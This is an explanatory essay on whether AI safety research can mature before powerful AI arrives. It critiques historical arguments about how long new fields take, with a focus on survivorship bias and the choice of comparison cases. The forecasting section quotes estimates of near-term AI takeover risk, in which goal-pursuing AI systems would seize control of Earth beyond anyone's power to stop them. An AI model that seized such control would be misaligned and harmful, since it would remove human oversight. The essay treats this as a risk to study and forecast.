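# Survivorship bias and the choice of comparison fields in historical arguments about how fast AI safety can mature

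## The argument that new fields take decades

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Its best-known branch, alignment, tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Nobody can tell from the technical work how many more years the field needs, so people often turn to history. They argue that other fields took decades to mature, so AI safety probably will too, and powerful AI may well arrive before it does. The strength of this argument depends heavily on which past fields one counts, and the fields that come easily to mind are mostly the ones that lasted.

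"Field" here means a group of researchers who share problems, methods and an identity. That is narrower than a topic, because people wrote about the dangers of thinking machines long before anyone made a career of it.

A short version of the argument appears in a reader's comment on an online post by Nate Soares, an alignment researcher. Soares had argued that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that four times as many good people will not finish in a quarter of the time, because each strong newcomer sets off in a new direction. The commenter agreed, arguing that the founders of a demanding new field have ideas striking enough to attract much of the young talent, who at first only add details to the founders' models. It often takes 20 to 30 years for a younger generation to work out serious criticisms of those models or find common ground between rival founders. So a major new field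 usually needs at least 30 to 40 years to become "normal science", the historian Thomas Kuhn's term for routine research within a framework that everyone accepts. Alignment was perhaps 10 to 15 years old at the time, and the commenter estimated that it would need at least another 25 to 35 years to reach even a modest degree of maturity.

The commenter also could not think of a case in which anyone had sped the process up. If there are none, that counts against field-building, the effort to create or enlarge a field through funding, training, conferences, journals and posts.

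Subtracting 10 to 15 years from 30 to 40 leaves 15 to 30 years, not 25 to 35. The words "at least" allow for a longer wait, but they do not raise the minimum from 15 years to 25. A forum comment need not meet the standard of a journal article, but ten years is a large error in an argument that time is short. A bigger problem is that the comment relies on a general impression of how new academic fields progress without naming any, so readers cannot check which fields its figure is based on.

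### The premises

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Past fields took at least 30 to 40 years to mature.
2. AI safety resembles those fields in whatever set their pace.
3. AI safety began in such-and-such a year.
4. Powerful AI will arrive before the field has had its 30 or 40 years.

In this argument, the date by which AI safety will mature is its origin year, the year from which its age is counted, plus the time that fields take to mature. If powerful AI comes before that date, the field is late.

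The estimate of how long past fields took to mature is subject to survivorship bias, the error that arises when people examine only the cases that passed some selection, such as success. A typical timescale based on genetics and computer science reflects only how long successful fields took. It leaves out attempted fields that dissolved after a few years, fields that have struggled for decades, and quite possibly small fields that finished their task quickly and left little trace. These omissions may bias the estimate in different directions, so simply lowering it would not reliably correct the bias.

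An exchange between two readers of Soares's post involved the same bias in the opposite direction. One recalled that brilliant people working together on a single problem had been incredibly successful. The other replied that this was remembering the winners, and listed some losers, including Project Orion, an American plan for a spacecraft driven by nuclear explosions, and Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government programme to build a new kind of intelligent computer. The second reader added that none of them had looked like a dumb idea at the start. Leaving out these failures made concentrated effort look more reliable than it was, whereas the cases missing from the argument about fields could make progress look slower than it was.

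The claim that alignment resembles older fields raises a different problem, the choice of a reference class, which is the set of past cases used to estimate what will happen in a new one. If alignment is compared with mathematics and physics, a timeline of decades seems natural. One of Soares's critics objected to this comparison because making machine learning systems more capable clearly has not required people to build up concepts over decades, and safety research might go the same way. The critic allowed that safety could need more conceptual depth than capabilities research. Even a complete and unbiased list of past fields would not settle this, since somebody still has to decide which entries are relevant.

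The field's age depends on which year is chosen as its origin. The field is older if counted from the first essays on the subject than from the first salaried research groups. The commenter's own range of 10 to 15 years leaves five years of uncertainty.

Another objection is to measuring in years at all, because Soares was worried about serial time, the part of a research task that adding people cannot shorten. Calendar years are only a rough measure of it.

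### Three meanings of maturity

Suppose all the numbers were right. It would still matter what "mature" means, because people use the word for at least three outcomes.

One kind of maturity is institutional. A field is established, or self-sustaining, when it has posts, students and journals, and can attract money and people without depending on a few people or funders. This kind of maturity leaves dated records, such as a society's founding year or a journal's first issue, so it is convenient for anyone collecting timescales.

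Another is a settled body of methods, where researchers broadly agree on what a good problem looks like and what would count as an answer. The commenter seems to have this in mind, since the comment describes a large community, several generations deep, that is no longer locked into its founders' fallible first insights. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* treats something similar as close to a precondition for success, and describes the prospects for aligning AI that is smarter than people as quite dim without some "science of artificial minds". The essay also argues that most research that helps people point an AI at a goal probably also helps them build a more capable one, so a science of AI would probably make AI more powerful well before it solved alignment. If so, the simple sum leaves out the fact that speeding up the science would also bring the arrival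 date closer.

The third is a solution to the problem that motivated the field, which can come before the other two or long after them. Cancer research has been an established field for generations, with well-tested methods, and cancer still kills millions of people a year. The Wright brothers, on the other hand, flew an aeroplane before there was much of an aeronautical profession.

Flight also appears in an argument that uses history to reach the opposite conclusion. According to *two reasons we might be closer to solving alignment than it*, Wilbur Wright thought heavier-than-air flight was fifty years away, and two years later he helped build the first machine that achieved it. An unsolved problem feels much the same whether the solution is a year or decades away, so researchers' sense that alignment is decades away is consistent with a solution next year. This seems right, but it is a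 weak conclusion, and the example is itself subject to survivorship bias. Wright's guess is famous because flight then arrived. Similar guesses that proved correct or are still unresolved do not become anecdotes, and without them nobody can say how often pessimistic guesses turn out wrong.

The comment mixes these meanings. It begins with normal science and ends with "maturity and applicability", as though a field that agreed on methods would also have usable answers. People worried about powerful AI need a solution, or at least something good enough to serve as one. The institution and the methods matter as ways of getting there, but they may not be the only ways. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and pioneered the training of AI models on people's ratings of their answers, thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence,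 meaning AI far more capable than humans. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises this view as a hope that AI systems will work out the answer themselves while speeding up AI research. A solution found that way would depend little on whether the human field was thirty years old.

### When powerful AI might arrive

Whether a wait of 15 to 30 years is alarming or harmless depends on when advanced AI arrives, and forecasts of that date vary widely. The forecasts also concern different events, so they are harder to compare than they look from the headline years.

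Christiano's forecasts are among the most urgent. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quotes Christiano telling an audience in Toronto in November that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", with meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months. By takeover, Christiano means that AI systems pursuing goals would control Earth as humans do today. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) records the comparison that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano puts the risk of takeover in the coming year alone at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). In the interview with Patel, Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that, if nothing slows the current trajectory, there could be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government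 within a year. The two figures are compatible because a superintelligence could have that power without using it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is at the same end of the range. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, even the most bullish of them gave only a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical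 rate.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar jump. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) forecasts that AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. The speed of AI's advance in mathematics was a large part of why he changed his forecast.

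At the end of November, Patel hosted Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil gives around a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mostly about whether AI systems working with a fixed stock of computing power could improve AI research enough for each gain to lead to the next, over many orders of magnitude. Erdil does not think the evidence for that is strong enough yet.

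Larger surveys give even later dates. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked its members when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It used a demanding definition of AGI, namely a commercial system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on nearly all useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median answer of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with strong records at prediction. Both medians assume that AGI comes before 2100, which both groups considered about 80% likely.

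There is good reason to suspect these dates are too late. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before the autumn's results in mathematics and METR's estimate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did better but still underestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected that AI would not solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind, among the most famous in mathematics, until about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. But 18 months is a short record, and much of it concerns benchmarks. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment. Todd's scores are a reason to doubt the 2050 date, but they don't establish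 a better one.

Calculating the field's age at each date, with 2010 as an illustrative origin year, shows how the spread affects the argument.

| Forecast | Event | Year | Age of a field begun in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers | 2027 | 17 |
| Christiano, in Field | End of the three-year period of high takeover risk | 2029 | 19 |
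| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030 | 20 |
| Erdil, in Patel | Full automation (median) | 2040 | 30 |
| Superforecasters, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* | AGI (median, if before 2100) | 2047 | 37 |
| Experts, in the same survey | AGI (median, if before 2100) | 2050 | 40 |

The argument largely holds against the early forecasts even if its figure is too high. A field that matured in 20 years, well under the comment's minimum, would be barely in time for Patel's date and too late for the two before it. Against the later forecasts, the argument depends on the exact figure. A field that took 30 years would mature just as Erdil's median arrives, and one that took 40 would be ten years late.

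The early part of each forecast matters as well as the median. The experts' answers imply a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, given that it comes this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives a field that matured in 2040 about a one in five chance of being late. For a field that matured in 2050, the chance would be about two in five. These estimates are rough because they multiply medians from separate questions, but they are good enough to show the approximate size of the risk. Moving the origin year back to 2000 would shift the date of maturity from 2040–2050 to 2030–2040. A field that took 30 years would then be ready in 2030, the year by which Patel expects AI to match the best experts.

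## The collections of past fields behind the estimates

Three collections of histories provide cases for checking the commenter's estimate of 30 to 40 years. But all three were compiled for other purposes, and only one records how long research fields took to become established.

Ditkoff and Grindle, who both worked at Bridgespan, a consultancy that advises philanthropists, published *Audacious Philanthropy* in *Harvard Business Review* in 2017. They wrote it for wealthy donors who had given large sums for years without seeing society change. They examined 15 social initiatives of the past century, from the campaign against polio to the legalisation of same-sex marriage in the United States, to find out what the successful ones had in common.

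*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) looks at how philanthropists helped small, young fields of research or advocacy to grow. Luke Muehlhauser worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, which expected to apply the lessons first to research on the risks of advanced AI. The eight cases are bioethics, American geriatrics, neoliberalism, the conservative legal movement, American environmentalism, animal advocacy, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. Cryonics is the freezing of people whom medicine cannot save, in the hope that someone can revive them later. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to build objects atom by atom with tiny machines.

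In about 2021, Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment asked how academic fields that aim to develop a technology become self-sustaining. They wanted to help people forecast new technologies and influence the order in which they arrive. Snodin wrote up the results for ten fields: AI, fusion power, quantum computing, RNA vaccines, solid-state batteries, genetic circuits, DNA nanotechnology, clean meat (meat grown from cells), atomically precise manufacturing, and "strategies for engineered negligible senescence", a programme to repair the damage ageing does to the body.

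### Where the cases came from

Ditkoff and Grindle selected only successful efforts for their sample, which Bridgespan (2017) announced as 15 of the "greatest social impact stories" of the twentieth century. Ditkoff and Grindle promise to explain why so many efforts "wither on the vine", but their sample includes none that failed.

Muehlhauser's sample is more mixed. The candidates came from Open Philanthropy's earlier work on the history of philanthropy, an almanac of American giving, colleagues' suggestions and Muehlhauser's own knowledge. One source was a spreadsheet of cases linked from a page called "Philanthropy's Success Stories". Muehlhauser then chose mostly by how closely a case resembled AI risk research, as Open Philanthropy saw it in mid-2016, and by whether good sources on its history were available. The first criterion is sensible if the aim is to learn about AI risk research,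 but the second favours fields that lasted long enough, or attracted enough attention, for somebody to write their history.

Two of the eight cases, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, grew very slowly, which is a failure rate of one in four. Half of the eight are political or advocacy movements rather than research fields, and without them the failure rate is two in four. It falls to two in five if law and economics, a successful academic field within the conservative legal movement, is added. With so few cases, the failure rate depends as much on what counts as a field as on anything in the histories.

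Snodin and Kinniment looked for fields similar to the emerging ones that matter today. Their method document, *Overview*, describes the choices as "important, ambitious technologies". They preferred technologies with a clear goal, fairly recent fields and relatively large ones, partly because data on large fields is easier to find. They also collected data on an eleventh technology, reusable spaceflight, but dropped it because most of the development had happened outside academia. That is reasonable in a study of academic fields, but it means the collection excludes technologies that companies or government agencies delivered without much of an academic field behind them.

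The two researchers had the most trouble identifying, and finding data on, fields that had made some progress but never became established. Snodin thinks their two examples of such failures, atomically precise manufacturing and engineered negligible senescence, probably reflect the circles the researchers moved in: futurists, the online rationalist community, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

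The three collections have 33 entries between them. Four of these are failures, but they cover only three failed fields, because atomically precise manufacturing is a later name for the programme that Muehlhauser studied as molecular nanotechnology. All three fields are futurist projects that have devoted supporters and still exist. None of the collections includes a field that dissolved within a few years of starting.

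### What the years measure

Eight of Snodin and Kinniment's ten fields became established, after 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years (median 18). The other two, atomically precise manufacturing and engineered negligible senescence, were still not established when Snodin wrote, one after 31 years and the other after 40.

Only one of the eight successes took at least 30 years, the minimum the commenter gave. This does not refute the comment, because it was about settled methods, while Snodin and Kinniment measured something closer to institutional survival, the point at which a field no longer depends on a few people or funders. They looked for an expectation of steady funding from varied sources, many research groups regularly applying for it, and a clear identity, including agreement on the main problems.

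Snodin and Kinniment judged that quantum computing was not yet self-sustaining in 1993, when a few theorists were working on it with general funding for basic science. Shor's algorithm, a method by which a quantum computer could break widely used encryption, followed in 1994. By 1996 parts of the US government were organising workshops and calling for research proposals, and Snodin and Kinniment counted the field as self-sustaining. Clean meat was a less clear case. In 2010 it had a plan for large-scale manufacturing and plenty of press coverage, but the Dutch government, a major funder for years, had recently cut its support. They thought the field could still have faded into obscurity at that point, and counted it as established from 2013.

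The dates depend on different kinds of event. Snodin and Kinniment's *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining* lists these events case by case.

| Field | Year established | Event behind the date |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | 1955 | Several countries admitted that they had reactor programmes |
| AI | 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop brought the early researchers together |
| Solid-state batteries | 1992 | Researchers made the first fully solid lithium batteries |
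| Quantum computing | 1996 | The US government announced its interest |
| Genetic circuits | 2000 | Two papers demonstrated the first circuits designed by people |
| DNA nanotechnology | 2001 | A US nanotechnology programme began, and several groups were active |
| RNA vaccines | 2005 | Researchers found a way to avoid extreme inflammation |
| Clean meat | 2013 | A prototype burger appeared at a public event |

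Some of these are technical breakthroughs and others are signs of official interest. Kinniment was unsure of the date for fusion and chose 1955 partly because it falls about halfway between the first false reports of success in 1951 and full declassification in 1958. A three-year error matters little in a 26-year history but would be large in a five-year one. Fusion, like cancer research, became established long before it finished its task, and decades after 1955 nobody had built a working fusion power station. A field also doesn't necessarily stay established. Snodin and Kinniment followed AI only until its first "winter", a collapse of funding and confidence in the 1970s, and Snodin says the field may have stopped being self-sustaining at some point between 1960 and 2000.

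The starting dates matter just as much. The two researchers date a field's origin to the year somebody first deliberately explored the technology. A reader of Snodin's report wondered whether clean meat looked so slow, and genetic circuits so fast, because clean meat was dated from the first idea and genetic circuits from the first actual work. Snodin replied that both were dated from the first work. As far as the two researchers knew, Willem van Eelen had begun trying to develop clean meat in the 1950s, whereas nobody worked on genetic circuits until much later.

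So the rule was the same for both, but it counts decades in which a field may have consisted of little more than one determined person. Counting from the 2005 manufacturing plan would cut clean meat's time from 63 years to eight, making it the second-fastest success instead of the slowest. The median would fall only from 18 years to 16.5, so it is a much safer figure to quote than the range.

Even the median is uncertain. Snodin and Kinniment usually spent 10 to 20 hours collecting data on a field, or five to six on the two they already knew well. They relied mostly on Wikipedia and web searches, which often led them to skim papers or books. Snodin warns against treating the results as forecasts for a typical field, and recommends starting from the words "for these 10 technology fields, our data shows". Large fields may take longer than small ones to become self-sustaining, in which case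 the preference for large fields skewed the sample toward slow ones. The median of 18 years also leaves out the two unfinished cases, and Snodin's estimate that accounts for them has a mean of 31 years.

Ditkoff and Grindle found much longer times. Nearly 90% of their initiatives took more than 20 years, and the median was about 45. Thirteen out of 15 would be 87%, so presumably only two were quicker. The campaign for motorcycle helmets in Vietnam is probably one of them. A foundation made one of its first grants for it in 2000, and helmet use rose from under 30% to about 95% almost as soon as a helmet law took effect in 2007.

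Most of those years were spent spreading a solution or a reform across a society rather than on research. Bridgespan's announcement describes them as the time it took to "diffuse results". In Bangladesh, researchers had developed a cheap mixture of sugar, salt and water for treating dehydration more than a decade before the campaign that brought it into ordinary households. Government clinics had packets of it, but most sat unused because the treatment conflicted with local beliefs and few rural families went to the clinics. Spreading the polio vaccine took even longer. The vaccine dates from 1955, and the effort to vaccinate the world went on for decades afterwards.

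This makes social campaigns a doubtful stand-in for research fields. A campaign to change the habits of millions of parents or smokers has to persuade them, and 80% of the initiatives also needed changes in government funding, policy or action. A research field can become established with a few hundred people and some reliable funders. A technique for making AI safer might need only a handful of companies to adopt it, although if they refused, legislation could take a long time. The 45-year figure is better evidence about how long adoption takes than about how quickly researchers can find the technique. Even for adoption it is imperfect evidence, because Ditkoff and Grindle picked the campaigns for the size of their results, and changing a whole society probably takes longer than changing one industry.

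Muehlhauser's main findings do not include a typical duration. The separate histories do give some dates. For example, four decades passed between a small meeting of neoliberal thinkers in 1938 and the dominance of their ideas in American and British economic policy by 1980. But Muehlhauser did not measure every case between the same kinds of start and end points, so averaging these time spans would produce a number with no clear meaning.

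### What the cases can show about success

Both the Bridgespan and Open Philanthropy studies offer advice as well as history, and here the missing failures do more damage.

Ditkoff and Grindle recommend five practices of successful efforts: building a shared understanding of the problem, setting "winnable milestones" with a compelling message, designing approaches that can work on a massive scale, creating demand for the solution, and correcting course when something goes wrong. Ditkoff, Grindle and colleagues (2017) report in *15 Success Stories of Audacious Philanthropy for Large-Scale Social Impact* that all five played a part in every initiative. They acknowledge that 15 cases are too few to establish causation, but still believe that following the practices can increase a philanthropist's odds.

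The main problem is that the sample leaves out failed campaigns, not that it is small. To know whether the five practices raise the odds of success, we need to know how often failed campaigns used them too. Suppose that one ambitious campaign in ten succeeds, and that every success uses all five. If nine out of ten failures also use them all, a campaign with all five has an 11% chance of success, barely above the 10% average. If only one failure in ten does, the chance is 53%. A study of successes alone would produce the same results in both cases, whether it covered 15 campaigns or 1,500.

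The article is still useful for correcting a donor who thinks that large social changes usually arrive in a few years, because it documents changes that took much longer. But the donor cannot use it to determine whether a campaign in its twentieth year is about to succeed or is one of the many that never will.

Muehlhauser mainly concludes that people have tried most of the "obvious" methods for building a young field, and that these "often work". For a research field, the methods include paying for workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres. The conclusion also draws on other cases that Muehlhauser studied briefly and did not write up. Of the eight, Muehlhauser investigated only bioethics fairly thoroughly, and describes the other studies as quicker, more impressionistic and more likely to contain mistakes.

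Cases picked this way can't show how frequently the methods succeed, so they don't support the claim that the methods "often work." In a hypothetical example, funders try the obvious methods in 100 young fields, and 12 of them grow. Historians write about all 12 but only four of the 88 that did not grow. Someone who samples the histories will find growth in 12 of 16 cases, or 75%, the same share as in Muehlhauser's eight, although the true rate is 12%. The real success rate could be much higher, but six successes out of eight are compatible with both a low rate and a high one.

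The takeaway is better supported as a claim that the methods *can* work, because one well-documented example is enough to show that, however it was found. Muehlhauser has little doubt that American geriatrics would have grown much more slowly without the John A. Hartford Foundation, which had put $451 million into the field by 2012. This is a reasonable but partial answer to the commenter, who could not think of a case in which anyone had sped a field up. Geriatrics already had journals, textbooks and professional societies when the foundation made it a priority, so the money helped an existing field expand, while the comment was about how long a new field takes to mature.

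Snodin and Kinniment's collection shows how much even two unsuccessful fields can add to a comparison. For each field and each year, mostly from 1920 to 2020, they recorded whether each of 29 factors was present. The factors include a prestigious advocate, an early prototype, and "risk-tolerant funding", which meant more than $1 million a year, in 1990 dollars, from sources willing to accept failure. All eight successful fields had such funding before they became established, but the two unsuccessful fields also had it for a decade or more. Without those two, the collection might have suggested that the funding was the key to success. Even some of the successful fields took more than ten years to become established after the funding arrived. Snodin concludes that this kind of funding is probably not sufficient. Whether it is necessary remains open, because every field in the sample had it,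 and the definition of self-sustaining almost guarantees that an established field will have it.

The number of factors present predicted fairly well how close a field was to becoming established. A field with fewer than 13 was unlikely to become established in the following year, while one with more than 20 was potentially quite likely to. The same person recorded a field's factors and chose its establishment year, so they might have favoured a year in which several factors appeared together. Snodin checked for this bias by testing how well the number of factors predicted establishment when the two were up to 30 years apart. The fit jumped when both came from the same year, as it would if the choice of dates had been biased. But a real turning point such as Shor's algorithm could cause the same jump, so the test was inconclusive.

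Neither of the two failed fields had an early prototype, and both faced pushback from mainstream scientists. All eight successful fields had prototypes in the years when they became established, and none faced that pushback during those years. This does not necessarily mean that a new field should build something early and stay on good terms with neighbouring scientists.

Snodin thinks it unlikely that both failures lacked the same two factors by chance, but suspects that selection played a part. Most failed fields are hard to find because few outsiders ever paid attention to them. The exceptions tend to be those that promised something spectacular, such as machines that can build almost anything or an end to ageing, and such goals are likely to be far from a prototype. Public attacks by eminent scientists also make a failed field easier to find. Snodin and Kinniment would probably never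 have heard of a modest technology that had a working prototype, met no pushback and then ran out of money.

How the fields were dated adds to the pattern. Kinniment dated solid-state batteries from the first fully solid lithium batteries, clean meat from the unveiling of a burger, and genetic circuits from the first working examples. These starting dates made it almost certain that a prototype would exist by the time each field counted as established.

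Pushback is also hard to interpret as a cause. Across the data, freedom from pushback was the only factor with a negative average correlation with the others. At −0.08 the correlation is very weak, but it fits the idea that criticism tends to arrive as a field becomes more prominent. Muehlhauser independently suspected that quarrels with established scientists had held back cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. The two studies are not fully separate evidence, however, because both include molecular nanotechnology. Muehlhauser was also very uncertain about this explanation, and allowed that the slow growth might come entirely from doubts about whether the technologies were feasible, in which case avoiding the quarrels would not have helped much.

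### Studies from 2025 and 2026

No comparable collection of dated histories seems to have appeared in the past two years. Recent research on how fields form relies more on publication records, which can cover far more fields than two people can find with search engines, but it still tends to start from fields that succeeded.

Chen and Yan (2025), in *Evolution of Cybersecurity Subdisciplines*, followed two research communities through the papers at their main conferences. One studies how people use security tools and has met since 2005, and the other works on financial cryptography and has met since 1997. Chen and Yan hoped to inform future research leaders who want to start a field, but they chose these two communities partly because both began with niche topics that became mainstream. The papers show, for instance, that research teams grew larger over the years. Without a community that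 stayed niche to compare them with, nobody can tell whether larger teams had anything to do with becoming mainstream.

Nakajima, Sasaki and Aida (2026), in *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas*, looked for a signature of emergence in the literature that a new area cites. They linked two older papers whenever a newer one cited both, and measured how sharply the resulting network divided into clusters. In superstring theory, graph representation learning and the study of networks with group interactions, the divisions weakened as the area emerged or went through a major change, meaning that largely separate literatures were coming together. Because all three areas did emerge, the study doesn't show whether the same thing happens in areas that later fade. The sample supports using the signature only to describe emergence in retrospect, which is how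 they present it.

A much larger study, *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026), built research areas from groups of 25 related keywords and scored them on measures that included growth over five years. It counted the top 1% in each of 19 disciplines as emerging fields. That also selects for growth, but the scoring produces a record of the other 99% too. In principle, someone could go back to areas that once looked promising and count how many failed to develop, which the older collections don't show. They would still have to trace people and funding, because a group of keywords is not a community of researchers and five years is too short to show whether a community has become established.

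For durations, the three older collections compare as follows.

| Collection | Sample | Failures included | Headline duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditkoff and Grindle | 15 social initiatives | None | Median about 45 years; nearly 90% took over 20 |
| Muehlhauser | 8 research fields and advocacy movements | 2 that grew very slowly | None |
| Snodin | 10 technology fields | 2, not established after 31 and 40 years | Median 18 years among the 8 established |

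## Why failed and fast fields are missing from the record

Snodin and Kinniment looked for failed fields and had trouble finding any. This was partly because of where they searched, but research fields that fail or finish their task early also tend to leave little evidence behind.

### How fields disappear

A field that lasts has departments, journals and former students to keep its papers, celebrate its anniversaries and write its history. When a field dissolves after four years, its members take jobs elsewhere and describe their earlier work in whatever terms suit the new job, and hardly anyone has a professional reason to write down what happened.

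Even single failed projects are hard to trace. Lehmann, Borggräfe and Gläser (2022), in *The Challenges of Identifying Significant Epistemic Failure in Science*, describe how they tried to find some so that they could interview the scientists involved. They started with 3,689 grants from the European Research Council and 678 from the US National Institutes of Health, all from programmes for risky research, where failure ought to be fairly common. They then looked for projects with three publications or fewer, searching one database after another and finally reading the acknowledgements in the scientists' own papers. Thirty candidates remained, or 0.7% of the total.

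A failure rate of 0.7% is implausibly low for high-risk projects. Lehmann and colleagues wanted reliable examples rather than a complete count, and a project can miss its goal and still produce four papers. But anyone judging from publication lists would see almost no failures, even among projects that funders had backed as risky. Journals for negative results do not make up for this, since only 20 of the 35 that Lehmann and colleagues found had ever published an original research article.

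The failures that people do remember are unusual. Max Delbrück, a founder of molecular biology, spent years looking for a biological counterpart to Niels Bohr's idea that light can appear as a wave or as particles, but never as both at once. Neither he nor anyone else has found one, and historians know about the search largely because Delbrück was famous for other work. Cold fusion is well known because it promised cheap energy and kept attracting sponsors long after most scientists had rejected it. Even a deliberate search for failures can turn up long-lived ones. A forum post, *Why do social movements fail*, examines the Spanish Enlightenment, which it dates from 1750 to 1850, and General Semantics, a movement to improve people's thinking, from 1938 to 2003. The first lasted 100 years and the second 65, and an attempt that ended after three years would be much harder to notice.

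Surviving fields do have people to write their histories, but those people are seldom neutral. *Functions and Uses of Disciplinary Histories* (edited by Graham, Lepenies and Weingart, 1983) covers how disciplines from geology to psychology have presented their own pasts. Its epilogue groups most of the purposes of such histories under "legitimation", because scientists and historians have used them to support goals they already favoured. Traditional histories of science celebrated heroes and also showed scientists whom they had better forget. Rival programmes that lost are therefore likely to get little space. Scientists who want a distinguished ancestry for their discipline also have a reason to claim an early founder, which would make its rise look slower than it was.

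Name changes hide other cases, because people looking for old fields mostly search under the names of current ones. In the 1940s and 1950s, cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, had its own conferences and well-known leaders. Much of its subject matter now belongs to control engineering, computer science and neuroscience. A search through today's university departments would hardly turn it up, whether one sees it as a failure or as a success so thorough that other fields took it over.

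Quick successes may be the hardest to find. Suppose a few engineers solve a contamination problem in chip-making, and after three years their solution becomes a standard step in every factory. Textbooks will describe the step, but the engineers had no time to found a journal or train many students. Nobody will call their work a field, so nobody will list it as a field that matured in three years. This is partly because a field is defined by a common identity, which takes time to form, and people who solve their problem quickly may never develop one. Nobody seems to have counted such cases. They might be common, or important problems might rarely be that easy.

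### Selecting cases by their outcome

Political scientists usually call this mistake selection on the dependent variable, where the dependent variable is the outcome a study tries to explain. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, describes the same gap that weakens the case for Ditkoff and Grindle's five practices. Studying only successes can show what they have in common, but not whether the failures had it too.

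Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for reversing a conditional probability, makes the gap explicit. Write S for success and F for some feature, such as a charismatic founder:

P(S given F) = P(S) × P(F given S) ÷ P(F)

A sample of successes gives only P(F given S), the share of successes that have the feature. Calculating the overall success rate, P(S), or the share of all cases with the feature, P(F), also requires data on the failures.

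Geddes tested for the problem in the argument that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Scholars had drawn that conclusion from Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, whose governments kept tight control over workers during years of rapid growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 for labour repression and compared the scores with growth in income per person between 1960 and 1982. Repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth among East Asian countries. Across a much wider set of developing countries, it accounted for 7%, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly.

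The East Asian result is the more worrying for histories of research, because a specialist could arrive at that sample just by studying a familiar region, without thinking about growth. But East Asian countries grew by an average of 5.2% a year, against 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa, so choosing the region meant choosing fast growth. Muehlhauser's preference for fields with good histories probably had a similar effect. *Selective Sampling of Empirical Settings in Organizational Studies* (2008) describes a similar habit in research on organisations, where studies concentrate on widespread practices and large populations because more data exist about them.

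Adding a few failures helps only with the questions on which someone compares them. The sociologist Theda Skocpol based a theory of revolutions on France, Russia and China, and used countries without revolutions to check some of its steps, but not the claim that foreign military threats help cause nearly all revolutionary crises. Geddes tested that claim on Latin American countries that had the social conditions the theory requires. Eight times, one of these countries lost a war and was invaded or lost territory. A revolution followed within 20 years only once, and two other revolutions happened without any such defeat. Geddes does not call this a refutation, because these countries were not a random sample either.

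The year in which a history ends can also bias it. The economist Albert Hirschman ended a study of Chilean inflation in 1961, when the rate had just fallen from 33% to 10% in two years, and suggested that countries learn to control inflation in time. Chile's later record showed no sign of such learning. A history of AI research that stopped in the middle of a funding boom could give an equally false impression of security.

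Failures can be missing from the record without anyone choosing to leave them out. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), Jerker Denrell argued that risky practices can look good among surviving firms even if they make no difference to performance on average. Suppose cautious firms always earn $5 million a year, while each risky firm has an even chance of earning $15 million or losing $5 million. Both kinds average $5 million, but if the firms that lose money close, the remaining risky firms average $15 million, and anyone who surveys existing companies will recommend taking risks.

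Krakovsky (2004) reports that the idea came to Denrell at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker praised their persistence and their ability to win support from sceptics. Denrell thought people would also need those qualities to fail spectacularly. The same is true of the founders of research fields, since spending 30 years on a field that never becomes established takes at least as much persistence as building one that does.

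A complete list of today's fields would not solve the problem, because it would leave out the fields that people tried to start but that did not survive. *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, by Waldner and Smith, describes the same problem in data sets that cover every existing country. Even though nobody deliberately selected the cases, the results can be biased if the factor under study affected which countries survived. Waldner and Smith treat this bias as related to selection on the outcome but distinct from it.

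Histories of successful fields are still useful. Geddes thinks such studies are ideal for working out how something came about and for suggesting causes that other studies can test. They can also show what is possible. If Snodin and Kinniment dated their fastest field correctly, it took five years, so not every new field needs 30.

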